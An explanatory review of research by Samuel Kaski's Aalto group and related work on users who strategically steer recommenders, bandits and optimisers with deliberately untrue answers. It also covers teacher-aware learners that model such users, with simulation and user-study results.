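# Samuel Kaski and colleagues on users who steer learning systems: machine teaching and the user's theory of the AI's mind

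## Why users' answers may not be plain data

Recommendation engines, search tools and many other interactive systems learn what a person wants from their responses, such as ratings, clicks, or yes-or-no answers. Most of these systems treat each response as a measurement of the person's taste. Between 2018 and 2020, Tomi Peltola, Mustafa Mert Çelikok, Pedram Daee, Samuel Kaski and co-workers at Aalto University in Finland argued that users often anticipate what the system will do with an answer and pick the one that should bring the next suggestion closer to what they want. They proposed that the system should therefore interpret answers using a model of the user that includes the user's own model of the system. The main statement of the idea is *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018), which first appeared under a different title and has Kaski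 as its senior author.

Suppose a film service shows a viewer a dull science-fiction film and then asks whether she liked it. She did not, but she is fond of the genre, the service has offered her little of it, and she expects a "no" to make it rarer still. So she presses "like". This is steering, which means giving an answer other than the literally true one to influence what the system does next. The service now wrongly records that she enjoyed the film. Had its designers allowed for her reason, it could have correctly inferred from the same click that she wants more science fiction.

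Users can also steer a system by withholding a response. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes a Spotify listener who ignores a "guilty pleasure" song for fear of getting too many like it.

### How an ordinary system learns from answers

The Aalto group's argument concerns active sequential learners, which are systems that choose questions one at a time and update after each answer. Such a learner has a model that links each question to its likely answers through unknown parameters, an algorithm that fits those parameters to the answers so far, and a rule for choosing the next question. Designers like these learners because people will answer only a limited number of questions, and a learner that chooses well needs fewer.

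The group's main example is a bandit, a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. It must balance trying new arms against using good ones. In a service that recommends films, each film would be an arm and each "yes" from the user would be a reward of 1.

Each arm in the paper's baseline has a list of numerical features, x. A second list, θ, holds the user's unknown tastes, with one weight per feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the products gives a score, xᵀθ. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts that score into the probability of a "yes", σ(xᵀθ). For example, if the only feature is 1 for science fiction and 0 for everything else, a viewer with θ = 2 says yes to a science-fiction film 88% of the time, and a viewer with θ = −1 does so 27% of the time. Both say yes to any other film half the time, since σ(0)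 = 0.5.

The learner has to infer θ from the user's answers. It starts from a prior that gives each weight a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², so a liking and an equally strong dislike are equally probable. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to update this distribution to a posterior, in which values of θ that made the answer likely gain probability and the others lose it. All the arms share one θ, so an answer about one film changes the predictions for every film that resembles it.

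Thompson sampling then picks the next arm. The learner draws a single θ at random from the posterior, works out each arm's chance of a "yes" under that θ, and shows the arm with the highest chance. An arm's chance of being shown therefore equals the posterior probability that it is the best arm. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, present the method as a way to balance using current knowledge against gathering new information. It needs no separate instruction to explore. While the posterior is wide, the draws vary a lot and so do the arms they favour, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, notes in defining the method.

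In the one-feature case with a prior variance of 1, a science-fiction film has a 50% chance of coming up next before the viewer has answered anything. That chance falls to about 33% if she answers "no" to one such film and rises to about 67% if she answers "yes". The viewer who pressed "like" on a film she disliked therefore roughly doubled her chance of seeing another from the genre, compared with telling the truth.

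The baseline does not allow for this. Its update step treats each answer as an independent draw from a fixed source whose yes-rate depends only on the film. Peltola and colleagues call such a source a naive teacher, meaning someone who gives the true, possibly noisy, response. Allowing for noise does not help much, because accidental errors tend to cancel out over many answers, while a viewer who wants more science fiction will keep erring in the same direction.

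Recommender researchers make the same assumption. Cen and colleagues write that the standard approach assumes a user will "like" a given video with the same probability whichever algorithm recommended it. If this is wrong, clicks collected under one algorithm show how people behaved towards that algorithm, and people may behave differently towards a new one trained on those clicks.

Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019), of the Aalto group, sort systems in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* by how much agency their model of the user includes. At the first level, designers specify in advance how the user behaves. At the second, the system learns a profile of the user's interests but assumes the user only reacts; bandits and most recommendation engines are at this level. At the third, the model assumes the user plans, but around a system that doesn't change. At the fourth, it assumes the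 user plans around a system that is adapting to her answers, as in the film example. They say that most existing work falls into the first two levels, and they leave open which level suits a given application.

### What users know about the system

To steer a system, a user needs some idea of how it works. In psychology, a mental model is a person's internal picture of how a thing works, which the person uses to predict what it will do. Theory of mind is the more specific ability to attribute beliefs, desires and goals to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Premack and Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have it. A theory of the AI's mind is a user's mental model of what an AI system believes and how it will react to input. In the bandit, the "belief" is just the posterior over θ, and a user has a workable theory of it if she expects a "yes" to bring more of the same.

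The term comes from Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), who tested in *It Takes Two to Tango* how well ordinary people can predict a program's answers. The program, nicknamed Vicki, answered questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. It had odd habits, such as naming a colour for the grass in a picture that had none. Without training, participants guessed its exact answer 21% of the time, less than the 31% they would have scored by always naming Vicki's most common answer to the question. After 50 examples with immediate feedback, they reached 51%. Showing participants the program's confidence, or the parts of the image that most influenced its answer, brought no significant further gain. In a separate test, people with no experience of Vicki expected it to be right 75% of the time, but it was right about 62% of the time.

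So people can quickly form a usable mental model, more from examples than from explanations, and the model they start with may be wrong. The groups were small, with two people per question in each setting. The result also doesn't directly show that people can steer a learning system, because Vicki did not learn from the people guessing its answers. Steering requires predicting how a program will change after one's next answer, which is harder than predicting a fixed program.

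In a 2006 experiment that Peltola and colleagues cite, Thomaz and Breazeal let people train a simulated robot with a reward signal. The designers had meant the signal as feedback on what the robot had just done, but people also used it to guide what the robot would do next. When the experimenters changed the learning program to take this guidance into account, the robot learned significantly better in a second study.

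MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether feedback on an action depends on how the learner has been behaving. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, and rated each step on a slider from −50 (a scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog's moves were scripted. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third it always took the passable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary, so its first step was the same for everyone. On average, participants rated that step 9.8 if they had previously watched a bad dog, −18.3 if they had watched a passable one and −10.8 if they had watched a good one.

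Individual ratings varied a great deal, but the difference between the bad-dog group and each of the other two was statistically reliable. Trainers rated a step by how much it improved on the dog's current behaviour, so a learner that treated their feedback as a fixed rating of the step would have learned something different from each group. The experiment is evidence against the passive-data assumption, but it does not show that people plan ahead, as full steering would require, because a trainer can praise an improvement without working out what the dog will do next.

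More direct evidence came after the Aalto papers, when Cen and colleagues built a music player and ran a randomised experiment with 750 people. They told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and gave everyone one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. People who read that it mainly watched "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly watched listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure. The researchers controlled which songs played and varied only what people believed about the algorithm and what they stood to gain from it, so the differences are hard to attribute to the music. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants reported steering the platforms they use themselves, some by keeping separate accounts for different moods.

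Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had engaged with or avoided content to influence what others would see. Such choices may carry little information about the user's own taste.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, a 2023 survey of research challenges, assumes that users will mostly choose what they like best, with some random error, but grants that people may deliberately answer direct questions about their preferences inaccurately. This position is closer than it looks to the view that users steer, because slightly more than half of users do not report steering, and even those who do presumably answer many questions without trying to steer. A system that assumed steering everywhere would also make mistakes, so the Aalto group also built a learner that weighs whether or not a user is steering.

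### Machine teaching

The group used machine teaching to describe users who steer a learning system. Machine teaching is the problem of choosing the data that lead a known learner to a target with the least effort. The teacher already knows the target but can convey it only through examples.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple task to show the value of a teacher. A learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, given that points below the threshold have one label and points above it have another. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 labelled points if they are chosen at random. It needs about 10 if it picks the points itself, because it can halve the remaining interval each time. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, one just below it and one just above.

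A user facing a bandit cannot easily teach this way. She has the teacher's knowledge, but the system picks the questions, so she controls only her answers and cannot supply the two ideal examples.

In the classical setting, the teacher designs the whole dataset and the labels must be true. Peltola and colleagues say that earlier work on step-by-step teaching also required true labels, and they drop that requirement. It was never universal, though, since Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who must label each example correctly, from a lying teacher, who may attach any label. They give a case in which a false value teaches better than a true one. The learner has to estimate the slope of a line through the origin using ridge regression, which pulls every estimate towards zero. Suppose the true slope is 2 and the penalty that causes the pull is 1. The learner estimates a slope of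 1 from the true point (1, 2) but the correct slope of 2 from the false point (1, 4). The teacher knows about the pull and has to exaggerate the value to offset it.

The viewer who "likes" a dull film is doing much the same thing. She differs from the attackers in this literature, such as those who send specially written emails to shift a spam filter's threshold. They want the filter to fail, while she wants the service to find films that suit her, and her false answer helps it do so.

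Classical machine teaching also tends to assume that the learner does not account for being taught. According to Zhu and colleagues, the student in the vast majority of settings treats its examples as an ordinary sample. This is the passive-data assumption from the teacher's side. The Aalto group changed both the teacher and the learner. Their planning teacher chooses each response for its effect on the learner's next questions, and their teacher-aware learner interprets each answer as a possible attempt to teach it.

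### One paper, two titles

The main paper has three versions under a single entry on the preprint server arXiv. The group posted the first, *Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems*, in September 2018, and Peltola presented it at the "Learning by Instruction" workshop at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A revision under the same title followed in March 2019. The third version, from November 2019, is titled *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* and appears in the NeurIPS 2019 proceedings. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* is a separate short paper, written for a workshop on human-computer interaction in May 2019 and posted that December.

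The emphasis changed along with the title. The first two versions are about people using interactive systems, and their abstract ends with the lesson for designers that a system users can predict may also learn better from them. The third version opens with machine teaching as a problem in its own right, defines active sequential learners in general, and treats modelling users as the main application. The "passive user" of the earlier versions became the "naive teacher", and the "active user" became the "planning teacher".

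## How a system can model a user who is teaching it

To interpret an answer meant to steer it, a system needs to predict how a steering user would respond. The Aalto group first work out how a user who knows her own tastes should answer a bandit's questions. They then have the bandit work backwards through the same calculation to infer her tastes from her answer.

### The teacher's decision problem

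A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard way to describe a series of choices. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities that each action leads to other states, and a reward. Peltola and colleagues describe the user's problem this way and call it the teaching MDP. The state is the history of questions and answers, including the question the user now faces. Her action is her answer. The reward at step t is the score x_tᵀθ*, where x_t lists the features of the arm on offer and θ* holds her true tastes, which only she knows.

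The transition probabilities come from the learner's own algorithm. After each answer, the learner updates its posterior deterministically, then uses its query rule to pick the next arm, a choice that is random under Thompson sampling. The model assumes the teacher knows how likely each arm is to come next, but not which one will. The problem would be harder for a teacher who was unsure about the query rule, an extension the authors mention but don't pursue.

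The teacher's reward comes from the arms that the system offers, whatever she answers about them, so an answer, honest or not, matters only through its effect on which arms the system offers later. The value of answer y after history h, written Q*(h, y; θ*), is the total reward she can expect over her planning horizon if she gives that answer and answers as well as possible from then on. A planning teacher gives the answer with the higher value.

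The paper's main illustration has ten arms, evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 1. Each arm's features are a constant and two bump-shaped functions centred at 0.2 and 0.8. With θ* = (−4, 4.5, 6.5), arms near 0.2 give a reward roughly 60% of the time, arms near 0.8 roughly 90%, and arms far from both hardly ever.

Suppose the learner has no data yet and begins with arm 6. That arm pays off with probability 0.06, so a naive teacher will almost certainly say "no". A teacher who plans one step ahead should say "yes". Arm 6 lies between the two peaks but closer to the higher one, so it has more in common with the arms around 0.8 than with those around 0.2. A "yes" raises the learner's estimates for the higher peak and makes it more likely to try an arm there next, while a truthful "no" would push it away from that peak.

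The same formulation covers learners that are not bandits. In another example from the paper, a classifier asks for ten labels from a pool of 60 data points, each time choosing the point it is least sure of. The authors chose a pattern of data on which this rule does badly. The teacher plans all ten answers in advance to maximise the classifier's final accuracy, and she gives some wrong labels because they lead the classifier to ask about more representative points later.

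The MDP is the system's model of a person's strategic thinking, not a claim that people solve MDPs in their heads. A person could arrive at similar answers by intuition.

An attacker could use the same planning method for data poisoning, the kind of attack that spammers use on a filter. A designer who fears poisoning tries to make the system resist false answers, but a false answer from a planning teacher is evidence of what she wants. The "yes" to arm 6 also resembles reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to help a reinforcement learner find good behaviour sooner. Unlike a learner trained with shaping, the learner in the Aalto group's second stage does not take such a signal at face value.

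### From the answer back to the goal

The teacher-aware learner sees the answer and has to infer θ. For any candidate θ, it can work out the value of a "yes" and of a "no" to a teacher with those tastes. It then assumes that she gives answer y with probability

p(y | h, θ) ∝ exp(βQ*(h, y; θ)),

scaled so that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1. The optimality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better answer. At β = 0 her answers are random and carry no information, and as β grows she chooses the better one almost every time. This formula replaces the baseline's σ(xᵀθ) when the learner updates its posterior.

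Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's goal from the actions they choose. Here, each question poses a separate planning problem, and the learner observes one action from each. All the problems share the same θ. A robot watching a person work usually has to learn how the world responds to the person's actions, but the bandit can compute this because the "world" the user acts on is a bandit like itself.

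If the user plans only one step ahead, the formula becomes p(y | h, θ) ∝ exp(β θᵀx̄_y), where x̄_y is the average feature vector of the next arm after answer y, with each arm weighted by its probability of being selected. The learner thus treats an answer as a choice between the average arm that follows a "yes" and the average arm that follows a "no". The user has already seen the current arm, so its reward is the same for either answer and cancels out.

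An invented example with two arms shows how much the interpretation matters. The user's tastes θ are either (0.25, −0.25), meaning she prefers arm 1, or the reverse. The learner asks about arm 1. It then picks arm 1 with probability 0.7 if she answers "yes" and 0.3 if she answers "no", and otherwise picks arm 2. If she prefers arm 1, the expected value to her of a "yes" is 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1, and that of a "no" is −0.1. If she prefers arm 2, the values swap.

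She answers "yes". With β = 20, a teacher who prefers arm 1 would give this answer with probability σ(20 × 0.2) = σ(4), or about 98%, and one who prefers arm 2 would give it with probability of about 2%. The answer therefore favours the first hypothesis by a factor of e⁴, about 55 to 1. A learner that takes the "yes" as a plain report gives it probability σ(0.25), or 56%, under the first hypothesis and σ(−0.25), or 44%, under the second, a factor of only e^0.25, about 1.28 to 1.

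Much of this gap comes from assuming that she is a very reliable planner. At β = 1.25, the two interpretations would give the same odds. The assumption also misleads the learner when it is wrong. A naive teacher who prefers arm 1 would still say "no" to it 44% of the time, and each time the teacher-aware learner would treat her answer as 55-to-1 evidence for arm 2.

### Naive or planning?

The group's remedy is a mixture model, which gives each answer the probability

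α × p(planning) + (1 − α) × p(naive),

where the two terms are the probabilities of that answer under the planning and naive models. The learner starts with every value of α between 0 and 1 equally likely and updates α together with θ. In the two-arm case, the first "yes" then favours arm 1 by about 3.4 to 1, well short of 55. Later answers can move the weight. Someone who says "yes" to arm 1 and "no" to arm 2 every time looks like a planner, because a naive teacher with such mild tastes would often contradict herself. Since the formula applies to each answer separately, it can also fit a user who steers only some of the time.

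### Why the nesting stops at three models

The system has three nested models. The outermost is the real learner, which infers θ and chooses the questions. It contains a model of the planning teacher, which gives the probability of each answer. The teacher model contains a simpler learner, an ordinary bandit that takes answers at face value, and uses it to predict the next arm.

A user might also know that the system treats her as a teacher, and the system might allow for her knowing it. Peltola and colleagues say that one could add further levels of this kind, but they assume that the user pictures a plain bandit, so the user they model is slightly wrong about the system. In the two-arm case, she expects the system to show arm 1 with probability 0.7 after her "yes", but a teacher-aware learner that started with even odds would show it with probability 0.98. Her mistake does no harm there,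 because the system moves further in the direction she wanted.

Interactive POMDPs, a framework that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi published in 2005, handle this kind of reasoning in general. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent cannot observe the full state, and in the interactive version the hidden part includes what other agents believe. These models are very hard to solve because the range of possible states and beliefs is huge, the number of plans grows exponentially with the horizon, and each level of reasoning about other agents requires solving the levels below it. The Aalto model avoids much of this computation because it has no outside environment, only a teacher and a learner acting on each other, and because it stops after the first few levels.

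In the framework's terms, the authors place the planning teacher at level 0, because she treats the learner as part of her environment, and the teacher-aware learner at level 1. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, count from the naive learner, so they put the teacher-aware learner at level 2. The depth of reasoning is the same, and they defend it as close to what people can manage.

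### The cost of longer horizons

A teacher who plans several steps ahead has to consider every arm that might come up at each step. With K arms and a horizon of T steps, there are Kᵀ possible paths for each first answer. With 100 arms and four steps, that is 100 million paths, and the learner would have to evaluate them again after every question.

Kaski and colleagues reduce the number of paths by using virtual arms. They replace the many possible next arms with a single average arm, weighted by the selection probabilities, and assume the learner asks about that one. The paths then branch only on the teacher's later answers, two ways each, which leaves 2^(T−1) paths, or eight in the example. The result is an approximation because a virtual arm is usually not something the system could show, such as a blend of a comedy and a horror film. It is exact if the query rule is deterministic.

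Because the reward is the score xᵀθ, which is linear in θ, the program can simulate each path once, store the total selection probabilities along it, and calculate the path's value for any new θ with a multiplication.

### When do false answers help?

The NeurIPS reviewers of Peltola and colleagues' paper found the idea interesting but the theory thin. After reading the authors' reply, one reviewer wrote that the paper still did not discuss why or when false labels help. The meta-reviewer called this the only significant reservation and said the experiments and toy examples were enough to support acceptance.

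It follows from the formula that a teacher who plans one step ahead should say "yes" whenever the arms that tend to follow a "yes" score higher, on average, than those that tend to follow a "no". A false answer helps when this rule conflicts with her opinion of the current arm. One cannot tell from the formula how often such conflicts arise, or how much false answers improve a whole session.

False answers can help even when the arms share no information, although another reviewer argued that they could not. Suppose two unrelated films would get an honest "yes" 60% and 90% of the time. A viewer who always says "no" to the first will send the learner to the second sooner. Shared features let the user steer in a different way, by saying "yes" to a bad arm to lead the learner to a good one, as with arm 6.

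Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, later showed exactly when a user of a simple recommender does best by clicking on whatever she likes. Their platform sorts films into two categories, say horror and comedy, and models each user as clicking only on horror, only on comedy, or on anything. A horror fan might also enjoy a few comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform classifies her as someone who likes anything and fills half her feed with comedies, most of which she dislikes. If she ignores the comedies she likes, she gets almost nothing but horror. Cen and colleagues prove that clicking on exactly what she likes is a user's best strategy if and only if everything she likes falls into one of the platform's categories. The proof requires that the platform rarely recommends at random and that she likes a larger share of one category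 than of the other.

The theorem's condition does not apply to the Aalto bandit. The theorem concerns the long run, where steering helps because the platform has no category for this user. In the bandit, the learner's model of a naive user is correct, and steering helps because the number of questions is limited.

False labels can also help when the learner does not choose its questions, as in the ridge-regression example. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis*, studied learners that adjust their parameters a little after each randomly drawn example. Suppose the learner predicts 0, the truth is 1, and each update closes half the gap between prediction and label. The true label moves the prediction to 0.5, while a false label of 2 moves it to 1. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the learner's error function, a teacher who adjusts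 labels in a similar way needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. With true labels, the number grows in proportion to the precision. This teacher compensates for a slow learner but cannot influence which example comes next, which is what a user steering a bandit is trying to do.

### A game without an equilibrium

One reviewer objected that the paper does not jointly model the teacher and learner as players in a cooperative game. Without an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone, the reviewer could not see why the combination works. The authors relate their model to interactive POMDPs but do not solve the joint problem.

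*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already defined such a game. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. In one example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A human who values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48 would, acting alone, make two paperclips (worth 1.04) rather than one of each (worth 1.00). The robot would then infer that she favours paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, a gain of 3.2.

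This is close to steering, but the human's action here has some value in itself, unlike an answer in the teaching MDP. The solutions differ more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for the best pair of strategies and show that finding it reduces to solving a single POMDP. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduces the computation and removes the need to assume that the human is rational. In its solutions to larger games, the human teaches and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching.

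So a joint theory was available, though for a different kind of interaction. The best pair of strategies assumes that the two players coordinated perfectly beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed in a real system. Someone who opens a film service for the first time has agreed on nothing with it. The Aalto model requires less of her, since she only has to guess how a simple system will react. The reviewer's point still applies, because her answers may stop being the best ones once the system interprets them as teaching.

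*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) has since analysed steering as an equilibrium, but for a platform whose goal differs from the user's. In its model, users commit to a pattern of engagement, and the platform responds in the way that maximises engagement. One example is a listener who wants calm music while working but gets carried away by a favourite singer. If the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm ones, she has to refuse them more than half the time, giving up some enjoyment now, before the platform gets more engagement by playing calm music.

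Shirali proves that the effort helps only users who look far enough ahead. Each type of user has a critical horizon, and users who look less far ahead than that end up serving the platform's goal. A signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, shortens the critical horizon considerably. In the Aalto model, the user and the system share a goal, so looking further ahead makes the user a better teacher, but she doesn't need to do it to keep the system from working against her.

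### Guarantees

The paper also contains no proof that a teacher-aware learner outperforms a naive one, as two of the reviewers noted. Yuan and colleagues later proved a result of this kind. In each round of their setting, a teacher sees a random batch of examples and picks the one that should help the learner most. A naive learner studies only that example. A teacher-aware learner also compares it with the examples the teacher passed over, since her choice is a clue to what she is trying to teach. Yuan and colleagues prove that the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress per step as the naive one, provided that the chosen example really is more useful than the runner-up and that the learner puts enough weight on the teacher's choice. Under further conditions, it also converges at least as fast overall, up to a small error.

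Yuan and colleagues point out that in their setting the teacher, not the learner, chooses from true examples, while in the Aalto bandit the system picks an arm and the user can only say "yes" or "no" to it. The bandit also has an easier goal, because it can perform well without learning θ exactly.

*Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (Wang, Singla and Chen, 2021) gives guarantees for teaching a learner that picks its own questions. The teacher returns the requested label and adds a second example for contrast, such as a dissimilar item with the same label. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to how many examples such learners need. In both papers, the teacher helps by adding examples, which a user with only two buttons can't do, and doesn't rely on false answers.

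For the platform with two film categories, Cen and colleagues prove that the platform never does worse with a strategic user than with a literal one, because it benefits from every click and she steers only to find more that she wants to click on. But they also show that giving the platform a richer set of user models can lower its payoff when users are strategic, because the users adapt to the new system. A teacher-aware learner has a richer user model, so experiments are needed to test whether it does better than a plain bandit.

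## Tests in simulation and with people

The Aalto group compared teacher-aware learners with ordinary bandit algorithms. They first tested both on simulated users, whose tastes and way of answering they could set exactly, and then ran a small study with people.

### Simulated users

In the main simulation, the arms were words. Peltola and colleagues drew 100 at random from a list of 10,000 and made one the target, which the simulated user wanted the learner to find. Each word's features came from word2vec, which converts words into lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The closer a word was to the target, the more likely an honest user was to say "yes" to it. The learner asked 30 questions per run, and the group ran the simulation 100 times, drawing new words each time.

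The simulated planning teacher looked one step ahead and had an optimality parameter of β = 20. If answering "yes" led to next arms that scored 0.1 higher on average than answering "no" did, it answered "yes" 88% of the time.

The group measured how much reward the learner collected and how well it ranked the words. They scored the ranking with the concordance index, the probability that the learner puts two randomly chosen words in the right order. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

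| Who answers | How the learner interprets the answers | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Naive teacher | At face value | Baseline |
| Planning teacher | At face value | Better than the baseline |
| Planning teacher | As teaching | Better still |
| Naive teacher | As teaching | Markedly worse |
| Either | With the mixture model | Close to the learner that guesses the teacher's type correctly |

Steering helped even when the learner did not model it, and helped more when the learner did. The damage in the fourth row occurs because the learner over-interprets honest answers, as in the two-arm example. The mixture model avoids most of this damage with little downside.

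The size of the benefits is harder to judge. The gain from steering a plain bandit is "small" in the March 2019 version of the paper and "marked" in the November version, although both list the same settings. Both versions rank the pairs in the same order, so the ranking is safer to rely on than either adjective.

The gain from steering a plain bandit also shrinks when many arms are good. The group checked this in a setting where an honest user says "yes" to the target 98% of the time and to an unrelated word 12% of the time. The user also says "yes" 73% of the time to a word whose similarity to the target is only 0.5, where 1 means identical. A learner soon finds such words without help. The first version of the paper, from 2018, used this setting throughout and also reported a small gain.

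Steering can backfire if the user is bad at it. When the group lowered β to 1 in the 2018 simulations, the planning teacher did worse with a plain bandit than a naive teacher would have. At that level, she picks the better of two answers only 52% of the time when their scores differ by 0.1, so her answers are nearly random, whereas an honest answer gives the learner some information about the current arm. Even then, the learner did better when it modelled her as an unreliable planner than when it treated her answers as honest.

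Other changes mattered less. Looking three or four steps ahead worked modestly better than looking one step ahead, with no clear difference between three and four. The results were similar with 500 arms, and with wines or leaves instead of words.

The wines came from a data set of 4,898 white wines with 11 measurements each, which the group used again to test teaching with learners other than bandits. After about 20 labels, a classifier predicting wine quality was nearly as accurate as it would have been with the full data. This supports the claim that the teaching MDP applies to active sequential learners in general. A person would probably teach less well, because the simulated teacher knew the right labels and could calculate how each one would affect the classifier.

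The same caution applies to the bandit simulations. The simulated planning teacher chose its answers with the formula that the teacher-aware learner assumed, so the learner only had to infer the teacher's preferences. The simulations show that the method works if users reason as the model assumes, but only tests with people can show whether they do.

### Guessing a word

In the study with people, the group asked ten university researchers to help a system find a target word as fast as possible. The participant knew the target. The system asked up to 15 questions, each about whether one of 20 words was relevant, and the participant typed "y" or "n". Each of the 20 words was the target once.

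Every participant worked with two systems, a plain bandit and a learner with the mixture model. The group randomised the order, made the two systems look identical and did not tell participants which one they were using. Participants received a cinema ticket for taking part, and a second if they helped the system find the word quickly enough.

After 12 questions, the mixture model had collected significantly more reward than the plain bandit (p < 0.01). Each person used both systems, so differences in skill between people cannot explain the result. However, the participants were just ten researchers, and the group ran a separate significance test after every question, which made a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. The reward came from the word2vec features, not from the participants' own sense of which words belonged together. The study therefore supports the claim that a learner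 with the mixture model can find its target faster when real people answer, at least in a small, artificial task.

This does not show that the participants were steering. The mixture model can update more strongly on each answer than the plain bandit does, and this alone might improve its results if people answer more consistently than the plain bandit assumes. Adding a third system that takes answers at face value but learns how reliable they are could separate the two explanations.

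The March 2019 version describes another comparison, which bears more directly on steering. Before the session, participants had rated how relevant every word was to every other, from 0 to 100. The group later gave these ratings to the systems as if they were answers, and the systems performed worse than they had with the live answers. People apparently gave more useful answers when they were trying to get a system to a goal than when they were only giving an opinion, as one would expect if they were steering.

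The difference could have other causes. Filling in a table of 400 ratings is tedious, and a rating of 40 does not translate neatly into a "yes" or a "no". Someone who has just seen several unrelated words may also accept a loosely related one without thinking about what the system will do next. Kaski and colleagues acknowledged that the study could not show that users' mental models caused the gain.

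### Exaggerating to an optimiser

Whether one word is relevant to another is a matter of opinion, so nobody can check which answers in the word-guessing study were untrue. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (2020), Colella, Daee and colleagues, again with Kaski as senior author, gave people questions with a visible right answer.

Their system used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the highest point of an unknown curve with few measurements. The optimiser keeps an estimate of the curve and a band showing how uncertain that estimate is at each point. It then queries the point where the sum of the estimate and the uncertainty is highest. Participants saw the true curve, the optimiser's estimate and its uncertainty band. They answered each query by setting a cursor to any height they chose on the screen.

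A false height can help when the curve has more than one peak. In the paper's illustration, the optimiser has so far queried points near a lower peak, and after a truthful third answer its model places the maximum there. If the user reports a greater height instead, the optimiser starts to explore an unmeasured area to the left.

The 21 participants were mostly people with a technical education. They did ten rounds of ten questions, then 20 rounds of five. Their score was the true curve's highest value among the points the optimiser had asked about so far, scaled from 0 to 100, so they could not raise it just by reporting large numbers. For comparison, the researchers ran the same optimiser on the same curves with truthful answers.

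The participants beat the truthful baseline overall (t(599) = 4.1, p < 0.001), and their scores also rose faster (p = 0.031). Only two people did worse than the baseline. One reported not understanding the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see what the system would do.

People's answers were off by 19.7 on average, on a scale where 0 was the truth and 100 was the largest distortion the screen allowed. The standard deviation was 26, with a long tail of large distortions, so many answers were probably close to the truth. People who steered moderately seem to have done best, though the authors judged this only by looking at a graph.

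Nine participants said they knew the statistical method behind the optimiser well, and 12 said they did not. This knowledge had no significant effect on scores overall. The scores of those who had it rose somewhat faster (p = 0.042), which may mean that they needed fewer questions to reach the same score. People could apparently learn to steer by watching the optimiser, without knowing the method well, although a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

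Seeing the history of answers and the optimiser's estimate seems to have helped people a great deal. In a small pilot where the researchers hid both, people steered much less well. Colella and colleagues give no figures for the pilot, but a much larger experiment suggests the same.

In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021) asked 800 people to teach a program where the borders lay on a three-colour map, without explaining how the program learned. Participants clicked on eight points per map, and the program learned the colour of each point and redrew its borders. Half the participants could also see the points they had already clicked.

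One version of the program gave each spot the colour of the nearest clicked point. People who could see their earlier clicks taught it better than random clicking from the second map onwards, while those who could not see them did so only from the seventh. The other version used a decision tree, which divides the map by a series of if-then rules. People beat random clicking with this version too, but did not clearly improve with practice. So people can learn to teach a program without any instruction, and how well they do it depends on the type of program and on how much of its state they can see. However, they could only choose among true examples and could not give false answers.

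Colella's study is the clearest evidence that people will give a learning system false answers and get better results that way. It covers only the second row of the table, because the optimiser treated every answer as true. Participants also had an advantage over users of real services, because they could see the peak they were steering towards and exactly what the system had inferred.

### Users of recommendation platforms

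The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues is closer to everyday use. It had 657 participants after the researchers excluded people with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour.

Participants who read that the algorithm mainly tracked listening time rated 3.0 fewer songs with "like" or "dislike" than those who read nothing about how it learned. The first group's instructions had not mentioned the two buttons, so these participants must have worked out for themselves that pressing them was less useful, rather than simply following a hint.

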